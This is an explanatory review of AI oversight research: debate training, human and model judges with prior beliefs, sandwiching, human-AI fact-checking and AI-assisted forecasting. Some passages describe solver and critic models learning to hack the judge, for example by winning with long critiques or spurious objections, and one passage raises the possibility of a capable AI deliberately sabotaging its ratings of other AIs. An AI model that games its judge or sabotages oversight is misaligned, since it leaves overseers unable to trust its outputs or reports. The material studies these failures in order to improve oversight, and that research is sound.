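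Without a critic, the solver soon learned to hack the judge, and its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, while a model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. This fraction measures how well the trained model does mathematics, so it can't be compared with the gaps in judges' accuracy above.

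Two points is a small gain, and the stability probably matters more. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training. A method that keeps its gains under further training is much safer for them.

The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words fixed this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers add some such restriction.

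They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the difference arose partly because that model had almost mastered its problems before training, which led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning artificially.

Later rounds also helped during training, although they had not helped in tests of finished models. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, the solver hacked it faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. It is uncertain whether the same rules would protect a human judge. Khan and colleagues' rankings of debaters suggest that different things persuade people and models, so a word limit that works for a model judge might leave a person open to other tricks.

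## Debates that run against the judge's beliefs

The experiments with hidden texts could not show how a debate affects a judge who already believes one of the answers, because nobody has an opinion about an alien ship's passengers before reading the story. Overseers will often have such beliefs, for example about medicine, technology or the likely effects of a policy.

Debate poses a particular risk for these judges because one of the two debaters always argues for what the judge already believes. Hearing a fluent case for that belief may make the judge more confident in it.

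A judge's prior belief can affect the verdict without any error on his part. Suppose he gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and the debate, read fairly, favours the claim by two to one. His odds should move from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%, so he still rejects the claim because the debate was too weak to outweigh his prior belief. If he instead reads the same debate as favouring his own side by two to one, his odds fall to 1:8, or 11%, which is confirmation bias. He rejects the claim in both cases, so experimenters can tell them apart only if they also ask how confident he was before and after the debate.

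### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited as judges 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing both reliable and unreliable web pages, and the judges could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for its assigned answer. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

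| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

After a debate, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate than after a consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so the difference between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges.

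Mainstream judges were easier for a consultant to mislead. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. People who trust official science may also be more willing to trust an adviser who cites sources. Judges switched in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant opposed their first answer, which seems to contradict Rahman and colleagues' claim that a consultant's disagreement often made judges resist.

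Judges labelled "mainstream" and "sceptical" gave almost equally accurate first answers. Someone who believes in masks may still not know how cloth masks compare with surgical ones, so the labels are a poor guide to whether a particular debate ran against the judge's beliefs. Confidence in the first answer is a better guide. After a debate, judges who had been wrong with low confidence (up to 40%) changed to the right answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for those who had been wrong with strong confidence (above 70%). This pattern alone does not prove bias, because a fair-minded judge would also be slower to give up a strong belief.

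Judges' confidence also became more realistic after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy, in which judges talked to a single adviser, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

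Some of debate's lead over consultancy may come from better and more practised judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers climate change.

### Unfamiliar science and loosely held beliefs

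Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten for each of ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each of the 507 participants judged only one question, under one of five conditions, so practice could not affect the results.

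Each participant chose first between two general statements and then between two specific ones. In one example, the general statements were that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The true specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights were not viable. A person who holds the false general belief will tend to pick the false specific statement, because the researchers wrote the two to fit together.

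In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their initial accuracy was worse than guessing because Carro and colleagues selected judges so that roughly half in each condition held the false general belief. Of the 45 judges here who held it, only nine (20%) began with the right specific answer, compared with 29 of the other 47 (62%).

After the debate, 19 judges had moved from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, a statistically significant change after correction for the number of tests (p = .028). But more judges started wrong than right, so random changes of mind would also have raised the score. If the 23 judges who switched had been a random sample of the 92, 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one, for a net gain of about four judges compared with the 15 observed. The debate probably helped, but by closer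 to 12 percentage points than 16.

In the consultancy condition, the scores of 80 judges fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Comparing the two groups' changes makes debate look better than it should, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to rise. The final scores differ by about nine points, with a standard error of about eight, and Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges.

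Tracking wrong and right first answers separately gives a clearer comparison. The published percentages are detailed enough to do this for both experiments.

| Experiment | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
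| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Judges corrected their mistakes about as often with one consultant as with two debaters, but they abandoned far fewer correct answers with two debaters. As with the hidden-text experiments, a consultant who was usually right would talk judges out of fewer correct beliefs, so the table probably overstates the benefit of adding an opponent in ordinary use.

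A false general belief did not noticeably stop judges from correcting a wrong answer. Among judges who began with the wrong specific answer, 13 of the 36 with the false general belief changed to the right one, as did 6 of the 18 with the true belief. The rates are similar, but the samples are small. Most judges who were wrong stayed wrong, and those with the false general belief ended at 44.4% accuracy, still below chance. Their confidence before the debate averaged only 58 out of 100, and someone who has defended a view for years might respond differently.

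The false arguments may have been too easy to see through. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with the matching general statement, so the one defending the false claim about supersonic flight had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. That debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", and its opponent pointed to Concorde. A dishonest debater free to choose its own arguments would probably have conceded that Concorde existed and disputed only the American policy. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the ten fields checked them.

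GPT-5.2 answered 84.8% of these questions correctly without a debate, far more than the people did with a debate. Much of the relevant knowledge was probably in its training data. Anyone who only wanted right answers and had no reason to distrust the model would have done better to ask it directly.

### Votes and discussions among judges

Human judges scored highest when their verdicts were combined. Carro and colleagues used answers they had already collected to form 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, the two voting rules differed by only two groups out of 72, which is no evidence that weighting by confidence helps.

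Some gain from voting is a matter of arithmetic. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy when individual judges are right more than half the time and reduces it when they are right less than half the time. The 65.3% is an average across groups in which most members held the true general belief, which were right 86.1% of the time after the debate, and groups in which most held the false one, which were right 44.4% of the time. An overseer who assembles a jury usually doesn't know which belief most of its members hold.

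Talking to other judges helped less than voting. In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person discussed the debate with two language models arguing opposite sides, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

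Judges' confidence was still somewhat informative. Across the debate and discussion conditions, 61.3% of verdicts given after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75 out of 100 confidence. Confidence was much more useful in Khan and colleagues' debates over hidden stories, where 94% of human verdicts at the same level of confidence were right.

### Why some model judges became less accurate

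Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates. The table shows accuracy for models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
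| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall are statistically clear. The paper's title contrasts people, who correct themselves, with weaker models, which do not, but much of that difference comes from their starting accuracy. The human judges corrected 35% of their wrong answers and lost 11% of their right ones. A judge with those rates gains from a debate only if his starting accuracy is below about 77%. If he started at 85%, he would lose nine points and gain five. Claude Sonnet 4 lost right answers at the same rate as people did (17 of 162) but had few wrong answers to correct. GPT-5.2 gained because it was much harder to mislead. It lost only 2 of 168 right answers and corrected 13 of 30 wrong ones.

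The small open models also tended to favor whichever debater came first in the transcript. After a debate, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect.

Carro and colleagues then instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. This time, debate reinforced the assigned belief in some models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true one. GPT-5.2's accuracy with the false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and human judges with false beliefs also moved towards the truth. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A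 model that kept the false belief may have followed the first instruction more closely than the second, so these results are weak evidence about how a real belief affects a judge.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with instructed judges. GPT-4o judges given the human participants' demographic profiles and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. Carro and colleagues think the two results may differ because assigned beliefs override a model's own knowledge to different degrees. In either case, a model told to imitate a sceptical person poorly predicts how accurately that person would judge.

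### Confident minorities on panels of models

Some researchers hope that several judges will be harder to exploit than one, if judges who see the truth can persuade the others. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of three or seven models. The models on a panel read a debate, gave their own verdicts and then discussed the debate. Some judges on each panel had the true belief and some had the false one.

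When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer during the discussion 25.1% of the time, and a judge in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach agreement, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges with the true belief were slightly more confident than those with the false belief (81.5 against 78.7), yet they changed their answers more often (29.3% against 21.1%). The difference in how often they changed their answers could be due to chance, but these results give no evidence that a confident judge who is right will persuade the panel.

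Accuracy also fell when panels were forced to agree. When most judges on a panel held the true belief, the majority was correct 92.6% of the time before the discussion, but the panel agreed on the correct answer 81.9% of the time. Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, which may explain part of the fall.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, whereas accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the mixed panels, minority judges with the false belief switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time, while those with the true belief abandoned it 11.1% of the time. The mixed judges also had different invented demographic profiles, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of profiles made the difference. When all the judges were copies of one model, panels of seven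 were not statistically significantly more accurate than panels of three under any of the rules.

### Carrying a correction over to a new question

An overseer can't hear a debate about every question, so debate would be much more useful if a judge who corrected one mistake then answered related questions better. Carro and colleagues tested this by having 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight, whose loss disrupted the market, or a test flight that showed supersonic travel to be unworkable. A judge who had learned from the debate that Concorde carried passengers could work out the answer.

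The judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% of the time on the new question after it. The p-value is 1.0 after correction for the number of tests, and the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have done no better than guessing. It would take about 300 judges to reliably distinguish a true score of 58% from guessing, even with a single test.

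Carro and colleagues argue for transfer on different grounds. Judges answering a new question scored 58.4%, almost the same as the 57.6% that other judges scored on the question they had seen debated. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse on the new question to 15 points better, so a substantial loss is possible. The new question may also have been easier, and checking this would have required a group that answered it without reading any debate.

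Correcting a belief may therefore help people answer related questions, but this has not been established. It should have been easiest to show here, because the researchers wrote each set of questions so that one general fact would point to the answers. They did not test whether someone who had been wrong about supersonic aircraft became more careful about nuclear fusion. Participants also answered the new question in the same session, so we don't know whether any improvement would have lasted until the next day.

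## People checking answers with an AI assistant

People who want help from an AI usually ask one assistant rather than set up a debate. They may ask it to explain its answer, then decide whether to believe it. In most experiments, people with a good assistant answer more questions correctly than people alone, but often fewer than the assistant does alone.

### The first sandwiching experiment

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people work with a 52-billion-parameter chat model. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, and another five answered questions about long stories from QuALITY with a five-minute limit. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. They could question the model however they liked and restart the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer again.

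| | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. People working with the model also did better than the model alone, which has seldom happened in later experiments.

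Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had scored far higher alone than the others (84% and 89%) and had beaten the model. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, so there was a reason to exclude them, but the results can't show whether the model helps people who know more than it does. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

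The model raised people's confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, which was more than their accuracy justified. When the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

*Confirmation bias*, which reanalyses these data, suggests that some of the gain on exam questions may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because they talked longer about harder questions.

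By a rough calculation, the pairs could have scored about as well as they did with this strategy, without ever catching the model in a mistake. Suppose a person either knows an answer for certain or picks at random from the four options. A score of 57.2% then means that he knows about 43% of the answers. The model, asked directly, also scored 57.2%. If he defers to it on the other 57% of questions and it is right on 57.2% of those, he scores 43 + 0.572 × 57, or about 76%, almost exactly what the pairs scored. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people didn't know, which would make this estimate too high.

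The strategy can't explain the results on the stories, because nobody knew those answers beforehand. For the stories, people asked the model for quotes and searched the text to check them.

The strategy also becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave hard QuALITY questions to GPT-5-mini, a small model released in 2025. It got 80.6% right by itself, more than the individual pairs of 2022 scored on ordinary QuALITY questions.

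### Questions on which people know little

The experiments in *Confirmation bias* used questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer them from their own knowledge. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, discussed them with an OpenAI model and answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time. When the researchers asked it directly, it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

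People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% when they used the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers. They did not always follow the model. The published figures imply that their final answers were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but wrong on about 100 of the 576 it got right.

Even the 72 successes depended partly on the model's inconsistency, and people would have found a more consistent model's errors harder to detect. In 20 of the successes, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people either noticed contradictions in its replies or worked out the answer from its replies to their questions.

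Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate. They were 73% accurate overall, compared with 69% for the others, which is not a clear difference. In an exploratory analysis, they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, much as an opponent had helped model judges notice a consultant's errors.

The second experiment gave people much more time, about 20 minutes of web research per question. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. All of them saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check the answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful, so better ones might have helped.

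Ten other people did the research without any AI and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result doesn't suggest that seeing GPT-4's answer helped.

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers think that people who had already seen the answer took support for any one of its claims as support for its conclusion. For example, an answer may state a legal rule correctly and then misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule and sees that the answer stated it correctly may trust the rest. The researchers did not test this interpretation by comparing these people's confidence with that of people who did the same research before seeing the answer.

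The researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy. Such a test would come close to showing whether any procedure beats ordinary use of a good model. Their own experiments covered only two simple procedures and used models that are now old.

### When a pair can beat both of its members

A review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias*, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in making decisions, while people creating content with an AI tended to gain. Studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall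 effect.

These are tendencies, and the pairs in Bowman and colleagues' experiment are an exception. Such exceptions are hard to achieve for a simple arithmetic reason. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions to committees of three people and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The questions included whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. These were the results per 1,000 questions:

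| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 498 | 155 |
| AI wrong | 127 | 220 |

The AI is right on 653 questions and the people on 625. Someone who always knew which to believe would be right on 780. The extra 127 are questions that the people got right and the AI got wrong, so consulting people can help only where they don't make the same errors as the AI.

But different errors are not enough. Someone who tossed a coin whenever only one side was right would get 498 + 141 = 639 questions right, fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, he must side with the people on some of the 127 questions without giving up too many of the 155 on which only the AI is right. If he is equally good at spotting both, he must choose correctly more than

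only AI right / (only AI right + only people right) = 155 / 282 = 55%

of the time. The requirement becomes stricter as the AI's lead grows. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the people's majority vote 49.9%, and only the people were right on 8.9% of questions. This implies that only the AI was right on 27.9%, so the required rate is about 76%.

When people disagree with an AI assistant, they have to choose between their own answer and the assistant's. If the assistant is a much better judge, they are wrong in most of these disagreements, and they need a reliable way to recognize the ones where they are right.

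### Sending each sentence to the better judge

A fixed rule can make the choice instead. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested such a rule at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence, such as one saying that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae, was factually accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had voted on each sentence to produce the answer key.

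The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and a program discarded the runs that broke the required format. The most common verdict among the remaining runs became the AI's answer, and the share of those runs that gave this verdict became its confidence.

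Under the rule, people judge a sentence if the AI's confidence is 0.62 or lower. Suppose 33 runs remain, about the average number. If 30 of them label the sentence accurate, the AI's confidence is 0.91 and its verdict stands. If 20 label it accurate and 13 inaccurate, its confidence is 0.61, and people decide without seeing the AI's verdict.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters, hired online, averaged 75.1%. The rule sent 280 sentences to people. On these the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%, or about 169 and 200 correct verdicts. The AI was right on about 1,513 of the remaining 1,638. The two scores are therefore

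AI alone = (1,513 + 169) / 1,918 = 87.7%

AI and people = (1,513 + 200) / 1,918 = 89.3%

This gain of 31 sentences was statistically significant. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but the rule used their answers only where they were more accurate. This worked because the AI's confidence was a good indicator of its accuracy, and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which may make the rule look better than it is, although a range of other cut-offs also gave some gain.

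### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

People were already more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences, but they might do better still with some help from it. Jain and colleagues tested nine displays, each with a different group of raters, and gave a tenth group no help. The displays combined up to five elements: search results, selected quotes, the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.

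| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The figure of about 45% is calculated from the other figures and shows strong over-reliance on the AI. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. They did better when it was right, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

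Search results and quotes were the only kinds of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. They improved verdicts where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. A quote can be genuine and useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Similarly, judges in the debates over hidden stories gained more from quotations than from arguments.

Raters who saw only the AI's verdict and confidence also over-relied on it, even though its confidence was never above 62% on these sentences. Raters offered double pay for reaching 80% accuracy over-relied just as much. A display with two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts caused no over-reliance but did not help either, perhaps because it was so long that raters ignored it.

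Jain and colleagues then collected enough ratings from people shown search results and quotes to take a majority vote. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy. Practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3%, because earlier participants could join again. In a later round, practised raters with no help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and search results and quotes made no clear difference. The full display, which included the AI's confidence, now lowered individual raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, so help that suits beginners may make practised raters less accurate.

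The full display resembles open consultancy, because the AI argues for the verdict it prefers, although raters could not question it. Raters did 3.5 points better with quotes alone, but the difference could be chance, and the AI was not a frontier model by the time of publication. This comes close to the missing test but isn't quite it. The 2026 studies by Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues don't supply that test either, because they compare combinations of people and AI with either working alone, not with people using a model freely.

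### Other tasks and stronger models

People are well suited to checking a sentence on the web, because the evidence is usually short and easy to find. Xu and colleagues tried similar methods on exam questions, long texts, fact-finding and deception detection, with more than 420 people hired online. Their best rule for choosing between people and AI scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The sample was far too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

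The rules failed mainly because they couldn't separate the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. On the deception tasks, the AI was about as confident in both. People could also contribute more on these tasks. In one set, they scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%, and they tended to notice attempts at social manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. So most of the gain probably came from people adopting the AI's right answers.

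In another method, the AI split each question into parts and gave people the parts it was unsure of. This seemed to help with questions about long stories but did not help detect deception. When given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Christiano's tree of helpers can also leave out the subtask that matters.

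Shi and colleagues revised both methods. They showed people three candidate answers in random order, without saying which the AI preferred. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a version of the subtask method that used Gemini, overall accuracy was 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

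The help therefore made people's errors more like the AI's. With three candidate answers, the share of questions that only the people got right fell from 12.7% to about 7%. This nearly halves how much a perfect choice between their answers and the AI's could add to the AI's accuracy. Committees recognized 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans by AI agents as unsafe without help, but only 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the method. With help, they did judge more of the safe plans correctly.

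Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the losses. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the models used as the standard could on two of the eight question sets. However, the over-reliance is consistent with what Jain and colleagues found when they showed raters a verdict.

Rules for choosing between people and AI did no better here than in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, models, kinds of help and measures of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, it scored on average 0.3 points less than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When one of Sonnet's right answers was compared with one of its wrong answers, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, which is well above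 chance but was not enough to pick out the errors that people could correct.

In all three studies, most raters had no expert training. Experts might catch more of the AI's errors and trust it less when it is wrong, so these results are weak evidence of how a radiologist or a senior programmer would do.

### Whether people will keep something to add

Jain has since left Google DeepMind to help found Sampura Research, a non-profit that aims to combine people and AI to judge AI behaviour better. Its founders expect people to retain some advantages over AI for many years. They also think researchers are too quick to replace human judges with language models, which are cheaper and faster to test.

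The first part of the case is that an AI that is better than people overall may still fail on cases they find easy. The results from Shi and colleagues support this for now. Sonnet's errors correlated less with people's errors (0.41) than with Gemini's (0.60). Always picking the better of a person's answer and a model's would therefore have given better results than always picking the better of the two models' answers.

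But the questions were not typical. Shi and colleagues kept only question sets on which a screening model had scored below 70%. They rejected many others because models already answered nearly everything correctly, which would have left people few errors to correct. The share will shrink further as models improve, unless people or their tools improve too.

Jain and colleagues also argue that trusted people would provide a check whose failures are unrelated to the AI's, which matters because a capable AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings of other AIs. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against that. The experiments suggest that people's judgments lose some of this independence once they see the AI's verdict. Asking people for their own judgment first might preserve it, and Shi and colleagues propose testing this. One participant in 2022 had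 done something similar unprompted, asking the model for separate facts before its overall answer so as not to "get primed into believing false answers".

Lastly, Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition the better judges of what people want. People's values also change, and an AI that predicts them well in familiar situations may not know what people would want in a new one. This argument would hold even if AI became better than people at every factual task.

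It is also the hardest part to test. When Sampura announced a public leaderboard for judges, a reader asked how it would score them on questions where reasonable people disagree, such as whether a chatbot encourages dependence. The same reader worried that researchers who keep tuning judges to a fixed score may end up exploiting flaws in the score, which is the problem better judges were supposed to solve. Another asked what a judge should do when people's stated preferences conflict with their choices. Someone has to decide which of the two an answer key should count as correct.

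## Foreseeing consequences and knowing one's own values

Researchers have hardly tested the claims that amplification helps overseers foresee more consequences and know their own values better. The closest evidence on consequences comes from forecasting, where researchers can eventually check predictions against what happened. For values, it comes from experiments in which an AI interviews people about what they want.

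### Forecasting with an assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six numbers for the end of 2023, at least five weeks in advance. These included how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December and how many commercial flights would operate on 31 December.

Each person was randomly assigned one of three chatbots. The first was GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to work like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record, by starting from base rates (how similar cases had turned out) and then adjusting. The second was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group's chatbot was an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

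Schoenegger and colleagues scored each forecast by its absolute difference from the true number, so a lower score is better. They limited the effect of extreme errors and divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, so that they could average the six questions.

| Error | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
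| Average, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the superforecasting assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%. But one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on this result. Some people seem to have confused the computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and the biased assistant's users did better on this question because they gave higher numbers. Without it, the reductions are 41% and 29%, though Schoenegger and colleagues decided to try leaving it out only after seeing the data.

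Surprisingly, even the biased assistant helped. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the number of flights by 46%. Yet its users had an average error of 0.03 on flights, compared with 0.39 in the control group. Most people have little idea how many flights operate in a day, so some guesses in the control group were probably off by far more than 46%, and even a poor estimate would have prevented such large errors.

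The medians support this explanation, because a median ignores how far off the wildest guesses are. When the Bitcoin question is excluded, the biased assistant nearly doubled the median error but reduced the average error. It probably prevented wild guesses but made typical ones worse. Such an assistant might therefore worsen the predictions of an overseer who already has a rough idea of an action's effects. Schoenegger and colleagues found no sign that skilled forecasters benefited less, but they measured skill with just three short questions.

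In the experiment, discussing numbers with a capable model may itself have been useful. However, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment does not isolate the cause. The control group also had a chatbot, so it doesn't show how people would have done with no assistant.

### Assisted people, skilled forecasters and AI alone

A small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* by Ming (2026), compared forecasts by people alone, people with an AI, and AI alone. Participants worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts. The questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and were settled between November 2025 and January 2026. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% would score 25.

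| | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's odds | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people who used an AI scored about 13.6 on average, hardly better than people alone and much worse than the models. Those who checked a guess against the AI did worse than if they had always said 50%. Ming thinks they used the AI to confirm what they already believed.

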